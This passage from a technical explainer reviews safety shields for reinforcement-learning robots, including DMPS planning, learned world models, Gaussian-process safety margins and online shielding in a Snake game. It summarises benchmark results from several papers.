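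RR = E[ I(s) · (V\*(s) − Q\*(s, b(s))) ].

Here b(s) is the backup's action in state s, and V\*(s) is the highest return the robot can achieve from s. Q\*(s, b(s)) is the highest return it can achieve if it takes the backup's action first. I(s) is 1 if the shield hands control to the backup in s, and 0 otherwise. The average gives more weight to states that the robot visits often or early.

Suppose the robot earns one point per cell, has a top speed of 5 and can change lanes at any point without changing speed. With γ = 0.9, the best behaviour from cell 3 at speed 4 is to speed up to 5, change lanes one step later and carry on, which gives a return of 50. If the robot brakes first, its best possible return is 45.4, so the regret in this state is 4.6. Once it has stopped in cell 9, the regret is 3.7 for each step it stays there.

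Stopping also affects what the policy learns. If the backup stops the robot at every obstacle, the training data may contain few examples of getting past one.

### A planner between the policy and the backup

Dynamic model predictive shielding (DMPS) keeps the safety check and changes what happens when an action fails it:

1. The policy proposes an action, and the simulator checks it as in MPS. If it passes, the robot takes it and no planning is needed.
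2. If it fails, a local planner searches for sequences of n actions. It accepts only sequences in which the backup could bring the robot to rest from every state along the way.
3. The planner scores each sequence by its reward over the n steps plus the policy's own estimate of the return after that.
4. The robot takes the first action of the best sequence and returns to step 1.
5. If the planner finds no acceptable sequence, the backup controller acts.

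The score for a sequence is

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ),

where Q is the estimate that the policy has learned in training. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate why the last term is needed with a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side. Both routes earn about the same over the next few steps, but the one on the right later runs through a puddle that reduces the reward. The puddle is beyond the planning horizon, so the planner can only take it into account through Q.

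A wrong Q can lead to a poor route but not to a violation, because every planned state must pass the safety check. The proof for MPS therefore still applies, under the same assumptions.

In the two-lane example, the planner can change lanes immediately at speed 4. The robot could still brake safely from cell 7 of the free lane, and this route has a return of 49. Another route has a return of 50 but passes through cell 8 at speed 5, which is too fast to stop before the obstacle. The planner rejects that route even though the robot would change lanes in time. DMPS accepts a return one point lower to keep the backup available.

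The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures and explores the most promising branches further. Banerjee and colleagues allow it 100 expansions. At each expansion, it samples ten actions, discards those that fail the safety check and uses Q for a first estimate of the others. The search can miss a safe sequence if its random samples don't include one, which is why DMPS still needs the backup.

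During training, each failed check adds two records to the policy's data. One gives the rejected action a large penalty, and the other stores the action the robot took instead, with its actual reward. As the policy learns, its Q estimates improve, which improves the plans. Eventually, the policy should produce most of the detours without calling the planner.

### Thirteen benchmarks

Banerjee and colleagues tested DMPS with a planning horizon of five steps on 13 simulated tasks. Five of the tasks have no moving objects. The other eight use each of four layouts with two kinds of robot, one that can accelerate in any direction and one with two driven wheels. One layout has obstacles that move in small circles. In the other three, the goal is behind one or two rotating circular walls, each with a small opening.

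They compared DMPS with five other methods:

- MPS.
- REVEL, which also guarantees safety but needs a worst-case model, so they ran it only on the five static tasks.
- CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which use expected-cost constraints.
- TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, trained here with a penalty for violations.

The table gives averages over five training runs. A shield call is a step at which the policy's action fails the safety check.

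| Task | Shield calls per run, DMPS | Shield calls per run, MPS | Return, DMPS | Return, MPS | Best return among CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle beside the route | 0 | 0 | 32.7 | 8.6 | 32.9 |
| Obstacle on the route | 0 | 0 | 20.2 | −1.8 | 34.1 |
| Underpowered car on a hill | 0 | 0 | 81.2 | 85.1 | 9.6 |
| Road with a speed limit, one dimension | 0 | 0 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
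| Road with a speed limit, two dimensions | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Moving obstacles, free acceleration | 9.3 | 144.1 | 13.2 | −1.3 | −4.2 |
| One gate, free acceleration | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 | −2.0 |
| Two gates, free acceleration | 4.5 | 28.3 | 12.7 | 11.5 | −3.6 |
| Two thick gates, free acceleration | 24.2 | 239.8 | 13.0 | −0.9 | −2.8 |
| Moving obstacles, wheels | 105.2 | 144.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 | −3.6 |
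| One gate, wheels | 3.1 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 11.4 | −2.4 |
| Two gates, wheels | 5.5 | 52.5 | 13.1 | 10.9 | −1.9 |
| Two thick gates, wheels | 18.4 | 106.2 | 13.0 | 8.5 | −2.5 |

The headline results are that DMPS made 76% fewer shield calls than MPS, the next best method, and earned 29% higher returns. The first figure matches the table, where DMPS averages 21.3 calls on the eight tasks with moving objects and MPS averages 90.4. The second figure seems to have the comparison reversed. Returns add up to 276 for DMPS and 197 for MPS, so DMPS earned 41% more than MPS, and 29% is how much less MPS earned. Both return percentages are rough because the tasks use different reward scales and the car on the hill dominates the total.

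The clearest evidence for planning comes from the two thick gates, whose openings leave little time to get through. When the shield intervened at the first gate, the MPS backup pushed the robot back outside, and in most MPS runs with free acceleration the robot still could not get past that gate by the end of training. DMPS robots got through the first gate early in training, but then often wandered or got stuck between the walls because their Q estimates were still poor. Later they reached the goal reliably.

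In many set-ups, MPS called its shield more often as training went on. The policy explored less and headed more directly for the goal, so it kept running into the same blocked route.

More than half of the difference in total return comes from the two static obstacle tasks, where neither shield was called in the final tests. The planner can't have helped during those tests, so any real advantage must come from what the policies learned in training. Chance may also have played a part, since the MPS returns on the first of these tasks had a standard deviation of 47.9 across only five training runs.

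CPO and PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward than DMPS when the obstacle was on the route, and MPS did slightly better with the car on the hill. The reduction from 144.9 to 105.2 calls with moving obstacles and a wheeled robot is uncertain, because both figures have a standard deviation of 39.9.

The three methods without a shield had negative returns on every task with moving objects. On these tasks, CPO averaged 4.0 violations per run, PPO-Lagrangian 7.0 and TD3 0.7. According to Banerjee and colleagues, the penalties led these policies to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles.

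### How far ahead to plan

Banerjee and colleagues prove that, given unlimited search, the recovery regret of DMPS is at most proportional to γⁿ, where n is the planning horizon. Their proof contains a more informative bound for each state in which the planner acts:

V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) ≤ 2Bγⁿ + ε,

where a is the planner's action, B is the largest error in the policy's Q estimates among the states reachable in n steps, and ε is the amount by which the search falls short of the best plan.

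If B is 10 and the search is perfect, the bound with γ = 0.9 is 11.8 for a horizon of five steps and 7.7 for nine. With γ = 0.99, the bounds are 19.0 and 18.3, so the extra four steps hardly help. Halving the error in Q halves the bound for either γ.

The proof also assumes that the planner is allowed to follow the best behaviour. In the two-lane example it isn't, because the best route passes through a state from which the backup cannot stop. The planner therefore loses one point however far ahead it looks. The bound is better read as comparing the planner with the best behaviour that keeps the backup available.

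A thorough search takes much more computation when the horizon is longer. On the task with two thick gates and free acceleration, the number of expansions the search needed to reach ten states at the full depth grew roughly exponentially as the horizon increased from two to nine steps.

On the same task, planning one step ahead worked much worse than planning five. Planning nine steps ahead led to faster learning than planning five, but the final performance was the same. Five steps were enough here, probably because Q estimated the value of what came after them.

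When the shield stepped in, planning took an average of 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimised Python on a single processor core. The simulation pauses during planning, but on a real car the planning time would add to the delay τ from the braking example.

A real robot can also keep moving while it plans. In *Shield-Loco*, Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026) tried this with a four-legged robot walking among objects such as packages and cables. Its learned policy turns target positions for the feet into joint movements 50 times per second. A separate program simulates the next few footsteps and searches for better ones if it predicts a collision. Like DMPS, Shield-Loco scores plans by near-term reward plus a learned estimate of later reward, but it lacks DMPS's backup controller and safety guarantee.

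In simulation, more search made the plans better and the robot's behaviour worse. These are the results for one of the three search methods:

| Rounds of search | Planning time | Planning steps with an unsafe plan | Time steps in contact with an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 ms | 12.8 | 29.5 |
| 3 | 259 ms | 9.1 | 28.6 |
| 6 | 639 ms | 6.5 | 45.8 |

With six rounds, the policy takes about 32 control steps before a new plan arrives, and the robot has moved by then. Shirwatkar and colleagues attribute the extra collisions to these outdated plans. Most of the collisions came from legs swinging between footholds or from extra steps by the policy, not from unsafe target positions. On the real robot, planning took roughly 200 to 400 milliseconds, depending on the horizon, and every run succeeded.

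### Choosing between safe moves on a grid

A robot on a grid can also get stuck if its shield always replaces an unsafe move with a stop. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) presents a shield that chooses among safe moves by their future value. It works with Dyna-Q, a version of Q-learning that also learns from simulated moves.

The shield first checks whether the policy's next N moves would all be safe. If not, it makes a temporary copy of the Q-values for nearby cells and updates the copy using simulated moves. Whenever a simulated move is unsafe, the shield replaces it just as it would in reality. A route that leads into a wall therefore loses value, because the simulated robot gets stuck there. The real robot then takes the move with the highest updated value, after a final safety check. It occasionally tries a random safe move,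 which helps it escape loops.

The shield changes a temporary copy of the Q-values because an obstacle may disappear. If it changed the originals, the robot might keep avoiding a route that had reopened.

Jin and colleagues trained a policy on an open grid and then blocked its usual route. In a second test, a gate that had been open in training stayed closed until the third step. The table gives path lengths relative to the shortest safe path, averaged over several starting cells.

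| Method | Path length, blocked route | Path length, closed gate | Time per step, blocked route | Time per step, closed gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield that only stops | Never arrived | 1.00 | – | 0.75 s |
| Predictive shield, N = 0 | Never arrived | 1.07 | – | 0.86 s |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.15 s | 0.94 s |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.76 s | 0.97 s |
| Policy retrained on the new grid | 1.00 | 1.35 | 0.72 s | 0.73 s |

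Looking one move further ahead was enough to get past the blocked route without retraining. At the gate, the shield that only stops did best because waiting happened to be the right choice. If the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, a detour would have been better, but this shield would have kept waiting.

The grids had at most 49 cells, and even the retrained policy took 0.7 seconds per step, so little can be concluded from these times about real robots. Jin and colleagues prove that the updated values lead to the best safe route only if the obstacles stay still, the model is complete and the horizon covers every cell the robot can reach. Moving obstacles are much harder to handle because an obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of a 49-cell grid. A shield with an absolute guarantee would have to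 avoid all 25.

### A search that takes over when the policy goes in circles

DMPS calls its planner when an action is unsafe, and SOFAI calls its slow solver when trust in the fast one is low. A third possible trigger is a lack of progress. *LiveSpec* (Khandelwal, Biswas and Sheth, 2026), a demonstration at a planning conference, switches from a learned policy to a search once the system has been in the same state three times.

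The demonstration deals with constraints that change during a run, as when a warehouse supervisor closes a corridor. An operator edits the constraints in a browser, and a shield turns them into a list of allowed actions for the current state. The policy, a version of PPO, can pick only from this list.

If the policy returns to the same state for the third time, A\* search takes over for the rest of the run. A\* looks for a path to the goal by always extending the path with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. It uses the same list of allowed actions as the policy, so the switch doesn't relax any constraint.

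The researchers tested each of three tasks without added constraints, with constraints that required a different route, and with constraints that blocked the goal more severely.

| Task | Constraints | Steps by the policy | Steps by A\* | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse delivery | None | 8 | 28 | Yes |
| Warehouse delivery | Different route needed | 10 | 28 | Yes |
| Warehouse delivery | Blocked | 2 | 198 | No |
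| Stacking blocks | None | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| Stacking blocks | Different route needed | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| Stacking blocks | Blocked | 3 | 15 | No |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | None | 8 | 0 | Yes |
| Sokoban | Different route needed | 15 | 0 | Yes |
| Sokoban | Blocked | 15 | 17 | No |

A\* was needed for a successful run only in the warehouse, where it made about three quarters of the moves. It was needed there even without added constraints, so the policy was also weak under unchanged conditions.

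It isn't clear whether the blocked tasks had solutions. Khandelwal and colleagues describe only the six solved tasks as feasible, but they report that A\* alone solved both constrained warehouse tasks. If those two include the blocked one, the combined system failed on a task that A\* could solve.

Applying an edit and taking the next step averaged 0.55 milliseconds over 75 trials. The published timings don't include the search, whose running time can grow exponentially with the length of the path to the goal.

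The list of allowed actions depends only on the current state and the next action. That is enough to enforce a rule against entering a closed corridor if the robot can stop within one step. For a vehicle with momentum, the list would have the same flaw as the next-state check on the cliff road, because closing a corridor just ahead could leave the vehicle with no safe action. Repeated states would also be a poor warning sign for such a vehicle, since it can crash without visiting the same state twice.

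## Robots whose planner relies on a learned model

The shields in MPS and DMPS prevent violations as long as their simulator predicts every movement exactly. Nobody can write such a simulator for a robot arm that handles cloth or bottles, so engineers train a model on recorded movements instead. The safety proof requires the model to cover everything relevant that the real system can do, which can't be assumed of a learned model. Any remaining guarantee depends on how wrong the model can be.

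### Small errors and thorough searches

Suppose a learned model of a balancing pole is off by 0.01 radians in every one-step prediction, always in the same direction. A leaning pole also falls further by itself, so suppose each step magnifies the existing error by 20%. After n steps, the error is

0.01 × (1.2ⁿ − 1) / 0.2.

That is 0.07 radians after five steps and 0.165 after eight, which is more than the 0.15 radians Bastani's pole was allowed to lean. A shorter horizon keeps the error down but makes the shield reject more actions.

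A planner adds a second problem because it picks the plan that the model scores highest, and a plan can score highly because of an error in the model. Suppose one in 1,000 plans is unsafe but scores higher than every safe plan. A planner that compares 10 random plans has a 1% chance of picking such a plan. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 plans and to above 99.9% with 9,000.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured this effect in models that compress each camera image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predict how it changes after each action. In one simulated task, the planner had to steer through a door into another room. It used the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 that the model rates best and samples the next 300 around those.

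The plan succeeded in 56% of problems after 11 rounds of search, 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60. Over the first 30 rounds, the model's predicted cost for the plan kept falling. An error in the training data made the model predict that each action would move the agent half as far as it did, so the search favoured actions that were too large. Limiting actions to the range in the data raised success after 30 rounds from 39% to 52%, while retraining on corrected data raised it to 82%.

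The faulty model had passed the usual test of predicting recorded movements. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) explains that this test is not enough because a planner has to correctly rank alternative actions from the same state, and recordings usually contain only one of them.

Tian and colleagues also found a repair that needs no corrected data. A small network estimates the action that would connect two consecutive predicted states, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match. This raised success to 76% and added 0.2% to the planning time. When each search stopped after 10 rounds and the agent could plan a second time, the standard planner succeeded in 88% of problems, so the repair made almost no difference. But a second attempt is useful only if the first did no lasting damage, which cannot be assumed when a constraint is hard.

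The component that judges safety can have the same weakness if engineers train it inside a learned model. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) warns that a safety policy trained this way can exploit the model's errors and overestimate how safe its actions are.

### Short corrections for a robot arm

Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Back on Track*, use a learned model only when a policy seems to be failing. Their main test used π0.5, a large pretrained policy that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They assume that they can run the policy but not inspect or retrain it. The system works in three steps:

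1. A monitor estimates how close the policy is to completing the task. If the estimate is poor, the planner takes over.
2. The planner starts from the policy's proposed actions and uses CEM to search for better ones, simulating ten steps ahead in the learned model. It scores each sequence with the monitor's own estimates.
3. The arm executes the first five actions, and the policy resumes. If the estimate is still poor, the monitor calls the planner again.

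The monitor learns its estimate V from 200 runs of the policy per task, each labelled only as a success or a failure:

V(s) = (1 − γ) + γ min{l(s), V(s′)},

where l is −1 when the task is complete and +1 otherwise. A state k steps before certain success therefore has the value 1 − 2γᵏ⁺¹, and a state from which the policy never succeeds has the value 1. With γ = 0.99, a policy that is sure to finish in 40 steps scores −0.32. If it has only a 60% chance of doing so, the score is 0.21, which is above the threshold of 0 and triggers the planner. Early in a run the threshold is higher, because every run starts far from completion.

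The researchers tested the system on ten simulated tabletop tasks, with 300 runs each. They shifted the starting positions of the arm and the objects, because π0.5 succeeded in 98% of runs without this change. They ran every test with and without the planner from the same start with the same random numbers, so the two runs in each pair were identical until the planner first took over. The table shows five of the tasks and the overall result.

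| Task | Success, policy alone | Success with planner | Runs rescued | Runs spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 66.7% | 93.7% | 86 | 5 |
| Put the wine bottle on the rack | 53.0% | 73.7% | 88 | 26 |
| Open the top drawer and put the bowl inside | 57.0% | 67.0% | 37 | 7 |
| Put the wine bottle on the cabinet | 80.3% | 79.3% | 9 | 12 |
| Turn on the stove | 98.0% | 98.3% | 1 | 0 |
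| All ten tasks | 72.6% | 81.5% | 369 | 102 |

The monitor called the planner in about 37% of all runs, including 94% of those the policy would have failed and 16% of those it would have completed. The planner then completed just under half of the failing runs, but it caused about three in ten of the otherwise successful runs it interrupted to fail. On the one task where results got worse, the model wrongly predicted that the gripper had grasped the thin bottle, and the arm sometimes knocked the bottle over.

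Falling back to the planner still worked better than falling back to a second learned policy. On four of the tasks, the original policy succeeded in 65.2% of runs alone, 80.9% with the planner, and 59.2% with LatentSafe, whose fallback is a learned policy. According to Crosby and colleagues, that fallback learns to stay among states from which the goal is reachable, so it gives little guidance once the robot has left them.

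On a real arm that had to open a cloth lunchbox, a different policy succeeded in 40% of 120 runs on its own and in 60% of 50 runs with the planner. Chance would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. The monitor never called the planner in 16 of the 50 runs, and all 16 succeeded. It called the planner in the other 34, and 20 of those failed, so detection was not what limited the success rate.

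One round of planning took 108 milliseconds, less than the 180 milliseconds the policy needed to propose its actions. Each round produced four actions, so planning added 27 milliseconds per action and the arm could keep moving.

These success rates do not measure how often the robot violated constraints. The planner's score measures only progress towards completing the task, so a correction could break a safety limit if the policy could still finish afterwards. Crosby and colleagues do not guarantee that a correction helps, and they list accumulating model errors and plans that exploit those errors among the causes of failure.

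### A safety margin that widens with uncertainty

Goodall checks actions much as MPS does but replaces the exact simulator with Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that give each prediction a mean and a variance. The variance is small near recorded data and grows farther from it.

The shield predicts where the policy's action would lead and then where a simple backup controller would take the system over the next N steps. It represents each prediction as an ellipsoid of likely states instead of a single point. The shield allows the policy's action only if every ellipsoid lies within the constraints and the last one lies within a set of states where the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely. Otherwise, it uses the backup controller's action.

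For a simple upper limit b, the condition is

μ + zσ ≤ b,

where μ is the predicted mean, σ the standard deviation and z the number of standard deviations the shield allows for, 3.82 by default. Suppose a pole may lean by at most 0.21 radians and the model predicts 0.15. If σ is 0.01, the shield has to allow for 0.188 radians and accepts the action. If σ is 0.02 because there is less data nearby, it has to allow for 0.226 and calls the backup.

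The proof limits the risk of each check and adds these risks up over the run. With a tolerance of 0.01% per step, a run of 200 steps stays safe with probability at least 98%, and one of 1,000 steps with probability at least 90%. These bounds depend on three assumptions about the model:

- Small changes in the state or action have limited effects.
- The real system stays within a known multiple of the predicted uncertainty. This has to hold with high probability, which is a separate condition from the 98%.
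- The predicted states follow a roughly Gaussian distribution.

Goodall tested the third assumption with 5,000 simulated samples per step. On the obstacle-avoidance tasks, the predictions failed the test at every step from the twelfth to the twentieth. The deviations were small, and a test with so many samples detects even minor ones. But an outcome with a probability of 0.01% occurs on average only 0.5 times in 5,000 samples, so the test reveals little about the rare outcomes the guarantee concerns.

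The proof also applies the tolerance to each step of a predicted recovery without adding up the risks across steps, so the bound it supports may be weaker than 98%.

The table compares average returns on six of the ten simulated tasks, with violation rates in brackets for the methods that had any. None of the three shields allowed a violation on any task in the final tests.

| Task | Gaussian-process shield | MPS | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
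|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole while moving | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152.0 (2%) | 171.0 (19%) |
| Underpowered car on a hill | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 (0.5%) | 73.2 (12%) |
| Obstacle on the route | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 (6%) | 34.2 (100%) |
| Two obstacles | 15.5 | −1.1 | 11.3 | 8.6 (8%) | 33.4 (100%) |
| Road with a speed limit | 23.0 | 22.7 | 22.8 | 22.9 (3%) | 22.9 (100%) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (2%) | 624 (100%) |

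The Gaussian-process shield matched the other two shields on safety, even though they had exact models and ran without the random disturbances it faced. It earned higher returns than DMPS on the obstacle tasks, but the difference is within the spread between training runs. On the pole task, all three shields lost most of the reward that the unshielded methods earned.

The shield prevented all violations only at the end of training. Some occurred early on, before the model had enough data. A robot that must never break a limit would therefore have to collect its first data another way, for example under the backup controller alone.

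The hopping robot's perfect score is also misleading, because the shield intervened at every step. The backup controller kept the robot upright, and the learned policy contributed nothing. Goodall attributes the constant interventions to how hard it is to find a backup that works over a large enough set of states.

The check is also slow. On the pole task with 1,000 data points, a 20-step check took 1.7 seconds, although checking 5,000 sampled futures instead took 36 seconds.

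### Low uncertainty, wrong prediction

A model can also be wrong where its uncertainty is low. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a model of a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. One of the shields they tested measured uncertainty by comparing the predictions of several networks. The networks had all learned from the same data, so their predictions were similar even in the slippery zone, and the uncertainty score stayed low until the car crashed.

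Gaussian processes can fail in the same way. Once training has fixed the hyperparameters, a Gaussian process's variance depends on where the data points are, not on the outcomes recorded there. If the floor becomes slippery in an area with plenty of data, the variance stays small until new data changes the model. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) similarly assumes that a neural network's predictions are unbiased wherever the model counts as certain.

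Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the cameras show one step later. Larger recent prediction errors widen the range of states the shield treats as possible, and the shield evaluates each action by the worst state in that range. The error rose as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, and the shield steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

The method took 40 milliseconds per step on a real robot arm, compared with 17 to 18 for the alternatives. It can only react to errors that have already appeared, so if ice began right at the edge of a cliff, the first large error would come too late to prevent a fall. The researchers state that the method provides no formal safety guarantee.

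### Planning under a learned safety condition

In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) puts the safety condition into the planner itself. A simulated robot has to reach a series of goals without touching hazards, and the planner chooses every action. Both the world model and the safety condition come from recorded runs.

A neural network estimates the distance from the robot to the nearest hazard and subtracts a safety margin. If h is the result, every planned step must satisfy

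h(next state) ≥ 0.95 × h(current state).

A robot 1 metre from the margin may therefore move at most 5 centimetres closer in one step, and a robot 20 centimetres away may move at most 1 centimetre closer. As long as the plan meets this condition, h never drops below zero in the model.

The planner first samples a few thousand action sequences to find a reasonable starting plan. It then approximates the learned functions with linear functions near that plan and solves the simpler problem exactly, repeating these two steps up to 40 times. Unlike a sampling planner, it can report that it found no nearby plan that meets the condition.

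Younger writes that the planner "enforces safety in the learned model rather than in the environment". In the main comparison, 21% of the planner's runs still ended in a violation, compared with 25% for two sampling planners that took the same time and drew 128 times as many samples. That difference could easily be due to chance, and it disappeared when Younger included all six ten-step models. Without the sampled starting plan, the planner's violation rate was 58%.

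The new planner earned more reward than the sampling planners when it looked 20 or 30 steps ahead, but each decision then took 2.2 to 3.6 seconds, compared with 0.4 to 0.7 seconds for 10 steps.

A wider margin helps only while the robot has room to keep it. On the easier of two tasks, increasing the margin from zero to 50 centimetres reduced the violation rate from 57% to 7%, but also reduced reward. On the harder task, which had more objects, the rate fell from 37% to 13% at margins of 10 and 20 centimetres, then rose to 43% at 50 centimetres, where the planner found no acceptable plan nearby on 26% of steps.

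### What happens when no safe plan is found

The systems differ most in what they do after a failed search or check.

| | Crosby and colleagues | Goodall | Younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the intervention | The policy seems unlikely to finish the task soon | A predicted recovery might break a constraint | None, because the planner chooses every action |
| What is assumed about model error | No limit, but the search stays close to recorded kinds of movement | The error stays within a multiple of the predicted uncertainty | No limit, but a fixed margin absorbs small errors |
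| What happens if no safe plan is found | The best-scoring actions run anyway, and the monitor checks again | The backup controller takes over | The best plan found runs anyway |

Only Goodall's system has a trusted alternative ready, although the robot may lose progress when the backup takes over, as it does with MPS.

Adding a fallback controller to Younger's planner could prevent many of its violations. Only 12 of 720 runs ended in a violation without the planner first producing a plan that failed the safety condition in the model. Before every other violation, the planner had produced such a plan within the previous ten steps, but the robot continued because it had no alternative. Younger suggests using these failed plans as a warning that triggers the fallback controller.

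Such a fallback would often take over unnecessarily, since only about 3% of the failed plans were followed by a violation within ten steps. It would also have to act while the robot could still recover, and the experiments do not show how many warnings came that early.

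## A snake game and a verified network: making the safety check fast enough

A safety check has to finish before the next command is due, or its warning comes too late to be useful. Suppose a controller sends a command every 50 milliseconds. The learned policy takes 5 milliseconds, the safety check takes 20 on average, and a planner takes 200. The policy and the check together take half the period on average, but the planner cannot finish in time. If one check in 1,000 takes 60 milliseconds, the controller misses 72 deadlines an hour. These misses may also come at bad moments, because the computation for a car varies greatly with the number of other road users, as Gruber and Althoff note in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*.

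*Physical AI* (2026) states the condition for meeting every deadline as

C_max + B_max + J_max < T_deadline ≤ T_c,

where C_max is the longest computing time, B_max the longest wait for other programs, J_max the largest variation in starting time and T_c the control period. All three terms on the left are upper limits, and the longest delay in a test is not necessarily an upper limit.

In four flights of a real drone, the safety filter in *FastBridge* (2026) took 34 milliseconds per cycle on average, but the slowest cycle took 72. Seven of 4,092 cycles overran, about one every 20 seconds of flight. None of the overruns caused a collision.

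Simulations can hide such delays because many simulators stop the clock until the policy returns an action (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026). In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) tested a learned filter for robot arms in a simulation that paused in this way. The filter takes camera images and a written rule, such as "avoid the wine bottle", and has 50 milliseconds per action. Its fast mode takes 43 milliseconds, nearly all of it to process the images and text. Its other mode compares 200 candidate actions and takes about 220 milliseconds. On one block-stacking task, the slower mode succeeded in 52% of runs and the fast one in 33%, but a real arm could not wait for the slower mode. Even the fast mode leaves only 7 milliseconds for everything else, and some actions may take longer because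 the 43 milliseconds is an average.

### Checking the next decision during the current one

A shield can start its calculation before the decision is due. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, give the example of a service robot in a corridor. It has nothing to decide until it reaches the far end, so the shield can use the time in between. Online shielding works as follows:

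1. When the robot enters the corridor, a program builds a small model of the near future. The model covers the robot's way to the next junction, the routes other robots might take meanwhile, and a fixed number of steps after the junction, called the horizon.
2. For each option at the junction, the program calculates the lowest achievable risk of a collision within the horizon, averaged over the places where the other robots might be by then.
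3. If another robot chooses its route and enough time remains, the program updates the risks.
4. When the robot arrives, the shield blocks options that are too risky compared with the safest one.

The update can change what the shield blocks. Suppose another robot is equally likely to turn left or right, and following it into a corridor carries a 40% risk of collision. Before it turns, the risk is 20% in both corridors, so the shield treats them the same. Once it turns right, the risk is 0% in the left corridor and 40% in the right, and the shield blocks the right one.

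*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the extended version of the paper, tests this on the two-player Snake game. A snake wins by eating all apples of its colour first or cutting off its opponent, and it decides only at crossings. The researchers timed 200 shield computations for each setting.

| Horizon | Average computing time | Longest computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 17 steps | Under 1 s | Under 1 s |
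| 20 steps | Under 1 s | About 3 s |
| Close to 30 steps | Over 10 s | Minutes |

If every corridor takes at least a second to cross, a horizon of 17 steps let the shield finish computing in time in every measurement. With 20 steps, the average computation time still fits within that second, but a snake could reach a crossing two seconds before the shield finishes.

The researchers state that their method has no upper limit on computing time, so it suits only systems that can do something else, such as wait, until the check finishes. They recommend it where the average time between decisions exceeds the average computing time. For a hard constraint, meeting that condition is enough only if waiting is safe. A service robot can usually wait at a junction, but a car approaching one at speed may not be able to.

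With a horizon of 15, a simple Q-learning policy never lost a game through a collision during training. It then won 96 of 100 games with the shield on, compared with 54 for a policy without a shield. The researchers also trained neural-network policies that earned a reward for cutting off the opponent, which requires getting close to it. The table shows these policies' wins in 1,000 games after training.

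| Training | Wins with the shield off | Wins with the shield on |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with a 1% risk threshold and penalties for blocked actions | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with a 50% risk threshold and penalties for blocked actions | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, no policy lost through a collision. The remaining losses came from opponents finishing their apples first. The differences between the four policies with the shield on were small enough to be chance, so training with the shield made little difference in this game.

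An agent with a strict shield can still lose games because it is slow to take apples. During training, a more cautious policy earned slightly less reward with a 1% risk threshold than with a 50% threshold. The stricter shield kept it away from apples whenever there was slight danger, which gave the opponent time to eat its own apples.

### Computing the shield in advance or during operation

The main advantage of computing a shield in advance is that each decision then needs only a lookup. However, the computation covers every state, including those the system never reaches. For a comparable game with several opponents, Jansen and colleagues needed about six hours to compute such a shield with a horizon of 10, even though they treated one opponent at a time. In Snake, the number of possible positions grows exponentially with the length of the snakes. With a horizon close to 30, computing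 the risks for all the thousands of decision states would take days.

Online shielding avoids most of this work because it considers only the near future. Lengthening the snakes from 10 to 15 cells hardly changed its computing time. Online shielding can also use the current map, for example after someone closes a corridor. But its computing time grows exponentially with the horizon, and if the system has to decide at every step, it has almost no time to compute between decisions.

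In a small, fixed environment, computing risks in advance is usually better than checking the model again at every decision. Heck and colleagues needed less than a second to calculate the lowest risk in every state of their models. Repeated checking can be slow even in a small game. In a version of Pac-Man, it cut *RECREG*'s speed from about 2,600 steps per second to 250, or to 27 when the program estimated risks from 10,000 sampled futures.

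Planning can also be done during training. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), a learned policy makes proposals and a safety filter checks them. For a robot arm, the two together took 0.25 to 0.69 milliseconds as the horizon grew from 5 to 60 steps, while a full planner took 5.7 to 39 milliseconds. The policies broke constraints in 0.6% to 7% of runs without the filter, and in none under normal test conditions with it. Checking a proposal is much quicker than searching for one, as in SOFAI's graph-colouring tests.

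### Running the shield only where the policy may fail

A trained policy is often safe in most situations, so most of a shield's checks change nothing. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) measured this in Particle World, where an agent with four distance sensors must reach a target without hitting a wall. The shield replaced only 5% to 11% of the actions, but running it at every step made each run take 31 to 40 times as long.

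They therefore use a neural-network verifier before deployment to find where the shield is needed. For a given range of inputs, the verifier either proves that the policy never picks an unsafe action or finds an input for which it does.

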